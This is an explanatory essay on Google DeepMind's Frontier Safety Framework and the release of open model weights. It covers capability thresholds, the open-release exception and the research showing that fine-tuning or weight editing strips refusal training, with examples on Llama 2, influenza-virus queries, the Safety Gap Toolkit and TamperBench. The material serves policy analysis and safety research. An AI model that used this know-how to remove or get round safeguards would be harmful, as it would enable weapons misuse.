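# Releasing model weights under Google DeepMind's capability thresholds for misuse

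## Open weights, safeguards and capability thresholds

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model with weights, the learned numbers that make it work, that anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the open-weight Gemma models and the closed flagship Gemini models. It also sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches one needs strong protections before the public may use it. These thresholds affect the decision to publish weights because some of the protections run on the developer's computers, and the rest are part of the weights, which anyone who has a copy can change.

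### What a download gives

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the output comes close to what the developer wants. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a government-initiated survey of the evidence.

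Expensive training produces a file of weights. The largest model in Google's *Gemma 4* announcement of April 2026 has 31 billion weights, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single data-centre graphics card. Compressed versions run on home computers, and the smallest models in the family run on phones without an internet connection.

People who use a closed model don't get access to its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends a request over the internet, and the developer's machines compute the answer and return it. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, but the altered version stays on the developer's machines.

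A person who downloads the weights can run the model privately, so its developer has no record of what they ask. They can also alter the model, by fine-tuning it or editing the weights directly, and share copies of the original or the altered version. By April 2026, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and built over 100,000 variants.

"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source", which usually implies a permissive licence and published training code and data. Meta's Llama models have a restrictive licence and no published training code, so Bengio and colleagues count them as open-weight only. The distinction matters little for misuse, because people can ignore a licence and need only the weights to run and retrain the model.

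### Two kinds of safeguard

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and sorts protections by where they operate. A model-level safeguard is part of the weights. The usual one is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of refusals, or on pairs of answers with the harmless one marked as better, until it declines harmful requests. A service-level safeguard, which the paper calls "system-level", runs on the developer's servers, around the model. Examples include filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans.

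One example of a harmful request is "How do I make a bomb?" Suppose one person sends it to a closed model and another types it into a downloaded copy of the same model.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check and account (service-level) | May keep the person out, or tie the request to a name | Absent |
| Filter on the request (service-level) | Can block the question before the model answers | Absent, or the user switches it off |
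| Trained refusal (model-level) | The model declines | The model declines, until someone trains the refusal out |
| Filter on the answer (service-level) | Can stop a harmful answer that slips through | Absent, or the user switches it off |
| Monitoring over time (service-level) | Repeated attempts can lead to limits or a ban | Absent |
| Later repairs (both kinds) | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who install them |

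None of the entries in the middle column is foolproof. People regularly find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and these work on closed models too. Developers respond by combining safeguards that tend to fail in different ways. If a filter and the model's refusals each missed one harmful request in ten, and their failures were independent, only one in a hundred would get past both. Real failures overlap more than that, but combining safeguards still helps, and the operator can see attacks and fix the gaps.

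Once someone has downloaded a model, the only safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can work on removing that unobserved for as long as they like. Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning can remove refusals, much as it instilled them. Developers can also publish filters with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers this valuable but points out that anyone with the model can trivially disable the filters, since they are separate programs that the user need not run. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google ran its own safety tests on Gemma 4 without filters, and it encourages developers who build on the models to add safeguards that suit their products. A hospital with a Gemma-based assistant has good reason to follow that advice, but someone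 who wants to build a bomb does not.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting downloads is misdirected, because attackers can also strip safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. The weakness is real, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless-looking training data can erode safeguards. But a company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the data, apply its filters to the altered model and shut that model down. It can do none of this when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy on their own computer.

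Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. This is why Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which contains the company's thresholds, pairs safeguards on use with security measures to keep the weights of dangerous models from leaking.

### Misuse and severe harm

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. "Using" covers asking, modifying and deploying, so a person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model and then asks it for help with an attack is misusing it, even though the developer never hears of them. The definition excludes accidents, as well as misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

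AI could make deliberate harm easier by giving one person weapons expertise and something like a large workforce, helping that person escape detection, and automating work that once needed accomplices, any of whom might have refused to help or revealed the plan. Police, laws and social norms developed when few people had such means.

Google DeepMind concentrates on severe harm, which it defines as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It gives no exact cut-off and leaves that judgement to society. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly counts, but a fatal self-driving car crash does not, since cars with human drivers crash all the time. For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour releasing a technology in stages and tightening the rules as problems appear, because precautions taken too early can sacrifice benefits without improving safety. Their example is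 airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying more dangerous. They single out severe harm because this approach cannot be used for a disaster too large to allow even once. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, for example, they had to rule it out by calculation.

Google DeepMind's thresholds cover only severe harm, and its definition of "severe" excludes harms that happen regularly. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, a grave harm that falls outside the definition because it happens regularly. A model can therefore be far below every threshold and still cause serious harm once its weights are released. Google handles such risks under other policies.

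### Capability thresholds

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using a model. An amateur may gain a great deal from a chatbot's instructions, while an expert who could already make a weapon gains little. Researchers can estimate uplift in a trial by giving some participants access to the model and measuring how much further they get than the others on a difficult task, usually a safe substitute for the dangerous one. The result depends on what people could use without the model. Google compares against a world without generative AI, and a comparison with models already available would generally give a smaller figure.

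A capability threshold is the point at which uplift becomes large enough to call for action. A rough example is the ability to help an amateur build a bioweapon. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Without mitigations, a model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google has set CCLs for three areas of misuse: weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for significant but not severe harm.

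The strongest safeguards are reserved for models that reach a capability threshold because safeguards have drawbacks. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless. Filters block harmless questions along with harmful ones, identity checks intrude on privacy, and tight security slows down the people who build the models. Shah and colleagues want the heavy measures to begin where "the risk justifies the cost", and Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity.

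Below the capability threshold, the developer can argue that the model is safe because it cannot help anyone enough to cause severe harm, whatever they ask of it. Above the threshold, the developer has to show instead that safeguards will keep bad actors from using an ability the model does have. Publishing the weights leaves the first argument intact, as long as the developer tested the model with its refusals disabled and with roughly as much effort as a determined attacker would make. The second argument fails after publication because most of the safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not released with the weights. Google DeepMind's threshold for deciding when a model needs safeguards therefore also serves as a threshold for deciding when to release its weights.

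### The benefits of openness

If withholding weights cost nothing, a developer could simply withhold them all. The case for publishing rests on several benefits.

The best documented benefit of releasing weights is research access. Outsiders using a closed service see little beyond the model's answers, while those with the weights can examine its inner workings, look for flaws and repeat one another's experiments. Casper and colleagues give the example of R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced of its time.

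Open weights also lower costs. Few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but many can afford to fine-tune an existing one. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuned versions for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Google's own examples include a Bulgarian-language model from the research institute INSAIT and work with Yale University on possible cancer therapies. Google has an interest in advertising its successes, but a general-purpose closed service might never have catered for projects like these.

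Open weights also help with privacy, because a clinic or a law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. A local model works offline, and its user decides when it changes, whereas the supplier of a closed model can alter or retire it at short notice.

Advocates also hope that open weights will keep power from concentrating in a few companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) weighs this against the risk of misuse. It says that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers publish the weights, while others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if their developers don't. The claim about power is harder to check than the others, because publishing weights lets more people use a model but doesn't spread the money and hardware needed to train its successor.

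The benefits of open weights continue above a capability threshold. A model that is more capable in biology is more useful to a cancer laboratory and may also be more useful to a poisoner, so withholding weights tends to sacrifice the most benefit where the danger is greatest. The field disagrees about release, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models and NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face on the side of openness. The division is approximate, since OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew.

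### The argument and three objections

A model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs strong safeguards, but people can train safeguards out of a model once its weights are public. A developer should therefore normally withhold the weights of any model that reaches that level, though it may publish those of less capable models.

One objection concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. If textbooks, search engines and earlier models already give an attacker most of the help they need, a threshold that ignores these sources will block the release of useful models with little gain in safety.

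Another objection is that withholding Google's weights protects nobody if attackers can use a rival's equally capable model instead. Google accepts that its mitigations will effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

The remaining objection is that the rule is too lax. A test measures what people can get out of a model at release, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and better tools or fine-tuning methods may later bring those copies up to a threshold that the original model didn't reach.

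## What Google DeepMind's documents say about releasing weights

Google DeepMind's main safety documents contain no outright ban on releasing the weights of a dangerous model. The April 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues gives reasons for withholding them but sets no rule. The Frontier Safety Framework, which Google has revised three times since May 2024, sets the conditions for release. Since February 2025 it has included an exception for cases where Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

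### The argument, step by step

With the sections of the paper that support each step, the argument runs:

1. A model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs mitigations, because the developer can no longer rely on an "inability safety case", a structured argument from test results that the model cannot do the harm in question (section 5.2).
2. Fine-tuning can remove trained safeguards. Section 4.1.2 is guarded about this and says "often". Section 5.2.3 is blunter: once outsiders have the weights, through open release or theft, they can remove current safeguards "with ease".
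3. Someone who holds the weights may also get round many of the other mitigations, such as monitoring and access restrictions (section 5.1). Section 5.6 therefore treats the security of the weights as a defence against misuse.
4. Developers cannot yet reliably delete a dangerous ability from a finished model, and methods that merely suppress it help mainly while the model stays closed (section 5.3.3).
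5. Nobody can undo a public release of weights (section 4.1.1).
6. Publishing the weights of a model above the threshold therefore gives attackers its dangerous abilities, permanently and without a dependable safeguard.
7. So a developer should normally withhold those weights, and may publish the weights of a model below the threshold.

Shah and colleagues state steps 1 to 5, while steps 6 and 7 are inferences. None of the paper's section headings concerns open release, and the misuse chapter mentions it only in passing. Section 5.2.3, for instance, mentions open-sourcing to explain why testers should examine a version of the model with no safeguards limiting its abilities.

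Some of the stated steps are better supported than others. Irreversibility needs little argument, and it gets only one word in brackets. The word appears in a passage about AI that speeds up research, which describes model weights as hard to secure once "(irreversibly) released publicly".

The claim about suppression matters more and is less certain. The paper sets a demanding standard for real removal, which is that restoring the ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. It says a method that met this standard would also be a strong defence against malicious fine-tuning. A developer could then remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model, and the argument would fail at step 4. The paper reports that researchers dispute whether any existing method truly removes knowledge from weights. Partial suppression still forces an attacker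 to use more resources, which the paper says reduces risk "particularly for closed models", so it doesn't rule out a benefit for open ones.

The premise that release removes the safeguards is also not enough to justify withholding the weights. The paper's sections on security are about theft, which has no benefits to weigh against the harm. Release does have benefits, so a reader could accept everything the paper says about safeguards and still think that some release above a threshold was worth the danger. The rule requires a further premise, that the expected harm will normally exceed the benefits.

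Shah and colleagues do not argue for that premise. Their definition of severe harm makes it plausible, because few gains in research or privacy would make up for an incident that significantly harms humanity. But a threshold marks a heightened risk of such an incident, and how much risk is worth taking depends on what the release would achieve. In section 3.6, on the benefits of advanced AI, they lean against the premise. They want significant evidence before anyone gives up those benefits, and they say "careful cost-benefit analyses are merited" where safety measures would limit them. They also present the Framework as their misuse strategy in practice, and it already contained the exception for open release when their paper appeared.

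### How the exception entered the Framework

Version 1.0, from May 2024, had no exception. Google wrote that weights need protection because releasing them may let people remove any safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". Every later version repeats this reasoning almost word for word. In version 1.0, Google also treated anything that reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning could bring out as part of a model's capabilities, and it designed its levels of deployment safeguards for models "and their descendants". Both provisions suit open weights, because strangers will fine-tune them and pass them on.

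If a model neared a threshold before suitable protections were ready, Google would pause its development or deployment, or take further steps to ensure that no model with critical capabilities was released unprotected. Read strictly, this policy came closer to banning the release of weights than anything in Google's later documents, because published weights have no security. But Google had not yet decided which protections each threshold required, so the policy's strictness was largely untested.

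In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each threshold, and the exception first appeared in the same passage. The company wrote that it might adjust its recommendations if its "empirical understanding of the risks changes". Its two examples were a model no more capable than others already widely available and a case where the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. The second example fits this condition poorly, since a judgement about benefits is not a change in the understanding of the risks.

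In version 3.0 (September 2025), Google added a summary of its criteria for accepting a model's risk and included the exception for open release. A favourable view of open release, previously a reason to revise a recommendation, became one of the ways for a model to satisfy the security criterion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the revision as expanding the risk domains and refining the assessment process.

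In version 3.0, Google introduced the criteria with "if, for example", which left it free to accept a model on grounds it had not listed. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Google shortened this to "if", so the list, which still includes the exception, now reads as complete.

| Version | Biological threshold | Recommended security | Open-release exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, or an expert to develop novel ones | Not yet assigned | None |
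| 2.0, February 2025 | Significantly assists an actor with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties | RAND level 2 | A reason to adjust the recommended security |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | RAND level 2 | Also a way to meet the security criterion |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a lower tracked level for significant harm | Level 2+ | As in 3.0, in a list no longer marked as examples |

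Version 3.1 is the latest version Google DeepMind lists. The company still used its two tiers of threshold in October 2026, when Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included separate biological and chemical assessments for each tier.

The baseline for measuring uplift changed along with the thresholds. In version 1.0, Google asked whether a model increased a non-expert's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means", and Shah and colleagues similarly compare it with "existing tools". Either phrase could include AI models that people already have. In version 3.0, Google adopted its present baseline, which excludes generative AI. It now considers other companies' models only later, when it decides which protections the model needs.

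### Thresholds and security levels in version 3.1

To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Version 3.1 has one CCL for each of the three areas of misuse, though Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. Only the weapons domain also has a misuse TCL, which is worded almost the same as its CCL except for the scale of the harm.

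The security levels come from RAND, a US research organisation, which ranks protections for model weights by the kind of attacker they are meant to stop. Google recommends level 2+ for all three misuse CCLs. This is RAND's level 2 with extra defences, such as background checks, simulated attacks and an incident team on call around the clock, to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google reserves levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

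Google's reasons for stopping at 2+ vary by type of misuse. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences to improve in response to a leak. For manipulation, it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to have ways of resisting it. For biological and other weapons, it admits that defence is difficult and that a leak "could be highly damaging", but it thinks the people who would gain most from such a model, who have low to medium resources, are unlikely to be able to steal it.

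That last reason does not apply to open release. It holds only if the people a model would help most lack the skill to steal it, and once the weights are published, even amateurs can download them. The security level that Google considers sufficient for a biologically dangerous model therefore doesn't show how dangerous it would be to publish that model's weights.

### The decision procedure

Version 3.1 has no separate procedure for open models. Publishing weights counts as an "external deployment", the same category as opening a chatbot to the public. Google's decision process has six steps.

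1. Google establishes whether the model is a frontier model, which it defines as one with general capabilities that approach or exceed those of its other models. For a model behind the frontier, it "may" run a lighter check to see whether a full assessment is necessary. A small open-weight model could easily fall into this second group.
2. Before a frontier model's first external deployment, Google assesses what the model could do without mitigations. The tests should allow for added software, more computing time and "other augmentations". Google no longer names fine-tuning here, as it did in 1.0. A later version of the model gets a full assessment only if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.
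3. If the model has reached no TCL or CCL, Google deems the risk acceptable, on the ground that the model "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.
4. If the model has reached a misuse threshold, its deployment mitigations must have brought the residual risk, meaning the risk left over once safeguards are in place, down to an acceptable level. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case.
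5. The weights must satisfy a security condition as well. There are three ways to do this: the weights have the recommended security level, or Google considers their security adequate for some other reason, or it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.
6. An internal "governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before the deployment goes ahead. Google may revise the assessment afterwards in the light of incidents.

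The exception appears only in step 5. The deployment condition and the security condition are separate requirements, although Google prints no "and" between them. Google describes the deployment condition as "required" for external deployments, and writes elsewhere that these take place "only after" the residual risk has passed review. Google therefore doesn't have to guard the weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it still has to show that its safeguards have made the deployment safe enough.

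That is hard to show for downloadable weights, since safety training is the only safeguard released with them. Google asks its assessors to consider how likely someone is to circumvent or deactivate the safeguards, and for published weights this is close to certain.

Another factor is the scale of the deployment, since small private deployments "may pose substantially less risk". Google can release a closed model to a small group first, which isn't possible with a public download. In September 2026, for example, it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

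The two remaining factors that could favour release are the record of past misuse and what people can already get elsewhere. If data suggest that few people try to misuse models at the threshold, weaker mitigations may be enough.

### The clause on other publicly available models

Google tells its assessors to consider the capabilities and mitigations of "other publicly available models". Google says that if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". In a longer version of the clause, another company's publicly deployed model must have reached the same threshold, and its mitigations must be less effective at preventing misuse than those of the model under assessment.

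This is easy to follow for a closed Google model. If a rival sells an equally capable chatbot with poor filters, an attacker has little reason to struggle with Google's better ones. The condition is much harder to meet for an open-weight release. A downloaded Google model has almost no protection against a determined user, so a rival model with working filters and account checks is better protected, and its existence doesn't justify the release. On the longer wording, the clause supports an open release only if an equally capable model is already public with safeguards at least as easy to defeat, which in practice would usually be another open-weight model.

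Google may also relax its recommended security level for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, since stronger protection would then achieve little. This test became easier to pass in version 3.0. Version 2.0 allowed comparison only with models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", which required some look at their record. Since 3.0, the other models have only needed to have weaker security, and Google has also applied the comparison to deployment. The objection from marginal risk concerns whether such comparisons are a sound basis for release.

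### A model below the biological threshold and a model above it

Suppose Google has trained a mid-sized model and wants to publish its weights. Google tests the model and finds that it gives people with low to medium resources no material help towards a biological attack, and that it is below the thresholds in the other domains. The procedure ends at step 3. Google doesn't need a safety case or special security, and it doesn't have to show that publication would do any good. Google is free under the Framework to publish the weights, though its other policies still apply.

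The decision to release weights then depends on the test. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each CCL to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. This margin is designed around Google's own testing schedule and gives Google time to prepare safeguards for a model it still controls. It doesn't measure how far outsiders might improve a downloaded copy.

A second model gives the same people enough uplift to increase expected harm at severe scale, so it has reached the CCL. Google can still offer it as a closed service. To do so, Google keeps the weights at security level 2+, adds filters, monitoring and identity checks, tests whether attackers can get past them, and writes a safety case for internal review. If the reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable, Google may launch the service.

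If Google wants to publish the second model's weights instead, it can't keep them at level 2+. It would have to use the exception, or argue that having no security is adequate because equally capable models are also unprotected. Either would satisfy the security condition. But Google would still have to meet the deployment condition by explaining in its safety case why the risk was acceptable even though anyone could disable the safeguards. With no comparable model already public, it is hard to see what that explanation would be. Google could cite a low rate of attempted misuse, but that is weak support when an attack needs to succeed only once.

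A model that has reached the biological TCL but not the CCL falls between the two. Both conditions apply to it, in proportion to the smaller harm, and Google requires no safety case. Google also recommends no security level for this tier, so it has to judge for itself whether the security is adequate or the benefits of release outweigh the harm. Earlier versions of the Framework set no conditions for such a model, so on paper the 2026 revision made it harder for Google to release the weights of moderately dangerous models.

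### A presumption, and who can overturn it

Google keeps the weights of models above a threshold private by default, but it can set that default aside. A ban would rule out releasing such models whatever the benefits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes close to a ban for one class of models. It generally favours weighing the benefits of release against the drawbacks, but calls it "irresponsible" to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

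The strength of the presumption depends on how one reads the deployment condition. On a strict reading, the presumption is strong. Google mentions the benefits of open release only in connection with security, so even very large benefits could not make up for an unacceptable residual risk. The exception would then matter only where the risk was acceptable for some other reason, such as the existence of similar open models or a future method of permanently removing dangerous abilities.

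A looser reading is also possible, because Google writes that "proportionality" is central to deciding whether a mitigation has reduced the risk enough, and that mitigations should balance "safety with innovation". If the acceptable level of risk can rise with the benefits of openness that a safeguard would prevent, a sufficiently valuable model could pass both conditions. The strict reading fits the structure of the text better, since an explicit exception for benefits under one condition suggests that they don't override the other. But Google interprets its own document, and nobody outside the company can hold it to the strict reading.

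Outside critics have focused on this reliance on Google's own judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security but objects that the Framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed" but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. The reviewer also finds that the governance section lacks detail, because it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The review asks for a clearer line between significant and severe harm.

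The review does not discuss open release, but its criticisms apply especially strongly to it, because Google cannot take back a mistaken release. The change between versions 2.0 and 3.1 adds to the concern. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils among the bodies that might approve its response when a model neared a threshold. In version 3.1, it names no councils and refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures".

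Google also publishes no criteria for weighing the benefits of a release. It does not say which benefits count, whether they include its own commercial advantage, or how large they must be. It also does not say whether benefits count if it could achieve them by safer means, such as giving selected researchers access to a closed model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts the benefits into four kinds: outside scrutiny of models, support for research, wider adoption and innovation, and a broader distribution of power. It adds that their size depends on whether the developer also shares training data, code and documentation. Google could use such a list to state which benefits it expects from a particular release and how much of each would remain if it kept the weights closed.

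Some discretion is unavoidable, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A fixed formula for weighing research benefits against the chance of a biological attack would probably be spurious. Publishing the reasoning behind a decision would be a smaller demand, but Google has not committed to that either. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments. The information it lists covers the model's characteristics, test results and mitigation plans, but not the benefits Google weighed against the risk.

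## Why safeguards do not survive the release of weights

Google's deployment condition is hard to meet for published weights because a downloaded copy lacks service-level safeguards, and anyone who has the copy can train away its model-level safeguards.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up more than filters, account checks and monitoring. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists other powers, such as limiting how fast someone can send requests, investigating suspected abuse and retiring the model.

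*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that after an open release, the developer also can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace an incident to its source. Google's own procedure takes the record of past misuse into account. For a downloaded model, Google would have to get that data elsewhere, perhaps from its closed services, where users know that the company may be watching.

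Releasing weights also lets users avoid watermarks, the hidden signals that identify text or images as machine-made. A company that hosts a model can add a watermark before the output leaves its servers, but someone who runs the model on their own hardware can skip this step. If the developer built the watermark into the weights, further training can remove it.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, filters published with the weights still help against accidents and unsophisticated users. But malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe while a provider is monitoring, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

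### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Refusal training comes later and is brief by comparison. The evidence suggests that it affects only when the model uses its knowledge of, say, pathogens, and does not erase that knowledge.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied artificial tasks, for which researchers can specify exactly what a model should be able to do. They found that fine-tuning rarely changes the underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which makes an ability appear changed or lost. When they trained a model further on a task that required the hidden ability, the ability returned after only a few small adjustments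 to the weights. That task need not relate to safety, so a developer can remove the wrapper by accident. Artificial tasks are much simpler than conversation, however, so this result suggests but does not show that safeguards in chatbots are shallow.

The measurement came from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a paper by researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind. A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and chooses each token in the light of the request and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is therefore a product:

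P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Safety training could change every factor in this product, but Qi and colleagues found that it mainly changes the first few. The model learns to open its reply to a harmful request with a phrase like "I can't help with that", and the rest of the refusal follows naturally. Training can therefore achieve a low rate of harmful answers by changing the opening alone, so there is little pressure to change the later factors. If the answer starts in some other way, those factors are close to what they were before safety training, and the model continues much as it would have then.

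This helps explain why so little fine-tuning can remove refusals. The new training only has to shift a few probabilities at the start of the answer, without teaching the model anything about weapons. The researchers trace several weaknesses, including some jailbreaks and the damage done by fine-tuning on harmless data, to the same cause. The 2024 version of the paper used Gemma and Llama 2 models, whose safety training the team thought was closest to that of leading closed models.

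Developers can make safety training reach deeper into a model's answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that introduces training examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. The resulting models also did better against attacks that get past the opening words. But someone who holds the weights can retrain the model's behaviour throughout the answer. Prateek Mittal, who co-wrote the shallowness paper, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots, and how to fix them* that deeper training is necessary for robust defences but not sufficient.

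### The studies of 2023

Google DeepMind's case rests partly on two experiments from 2023, which are now mainly of historical interest. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune for a fee. Training on ten purpose-written examples was enough to compromise the safeguards and cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the models' refusals. The experiment tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests, but a model can comply without giving useful help.

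Gopal and colleagues came closer to testing for danger. They held a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using both the original Llama 2 70B and a copy tuned to remove its refusals. The original mostly refused, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. This showed that the refusals had kept information from participants, but without a group that had only a search engine, the study could not show how much of it they could have found elsewhere. Carrying out an attack would also take much more than knowing how to obtain the virus.

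A third team, Lermen and colleagues, undid the safety training of the larger Llama 2 70B for under $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still cites that figure in 2026. Developers have done a good deal of work on safety training since these experiments, so these numbers alone would be weak evidence about current models.

### The gap between intact and stripped models

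Later measurements support the same conclusion. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, first as released and then with their safeguards removed.

They wanted to know how well a model would answer dangerous questions, but no public test of this exists, and publishing one with correct answers would itself be dangerous. They used two substitutes. For compliance, they put 1,111 openly harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks to the models and recorded how often each model answered. For knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on related but mostly harmless science, which models rarely refuse. They then multiplied the results:

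effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The "safety gap" is the difference in this score between the stripped model and the intact one.

In the biology tests on Llama 3, most models with their safeguards intact complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while models with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy on the science questions, as one would expect if refusal training suppresses answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

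Removing safeguards raises a larger model's score more, even when refusals work equally well at both sizes. Suppose that every model complies with 5% of harmful requests with its safeguards intact and 95% without them. Removing the safeguards then raises the smallest model's score from about 0.03 to 0.52, an increase of roughly 0.5, and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81, an increase of nearly 0.8.

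The gap therefore widens mostly because larger models contain more knowledge, nearly all of which stays hidden until their refusals are removed. The scores of intact models stay low and roughly level as size increases, except for Llama 3.3 70B, which was unusually compliant. A developer who looked only at intact models could conclude that a model with 405 billion weights was about as dangerous as one with 1 billion.

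The score is rough. Multiplying the two results assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues concede that this may overstate the danger. Each question has four options, so a model that refused nothing and guessed every answer would still score about 0.25. The study also covers only two model families, neither of which has safeguards designed to withstand tampering. These limitations do not affect the finding that compliance changed enormously while knowledge hardly changed.

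Removing safeguards can make a model worse at other tasks. Fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, though the loss was smaller in larger models. One method that edits the weights directly, without any training, caused no noticeable loss, so an attacker can remove safeguards without having to accept a worse model.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) counted tampering as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability, because a badly damaged model may sound harmful without being any use to an attacker. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 attempts at finding good settings for each combination. An automated grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.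 Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions that researchers had specially hardened.

Most of those models were small, with no more than 8 billion weights, and a convincing answer is not necessarily correct. Still, it is striking that none of the models was resistant. Other methods meant to make safeguards last have also disappointed so far. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous material.

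Developers of open models accept that releasing weights undermines safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release, and says that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Z.ai is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, so it has reason to dispute this if it can.

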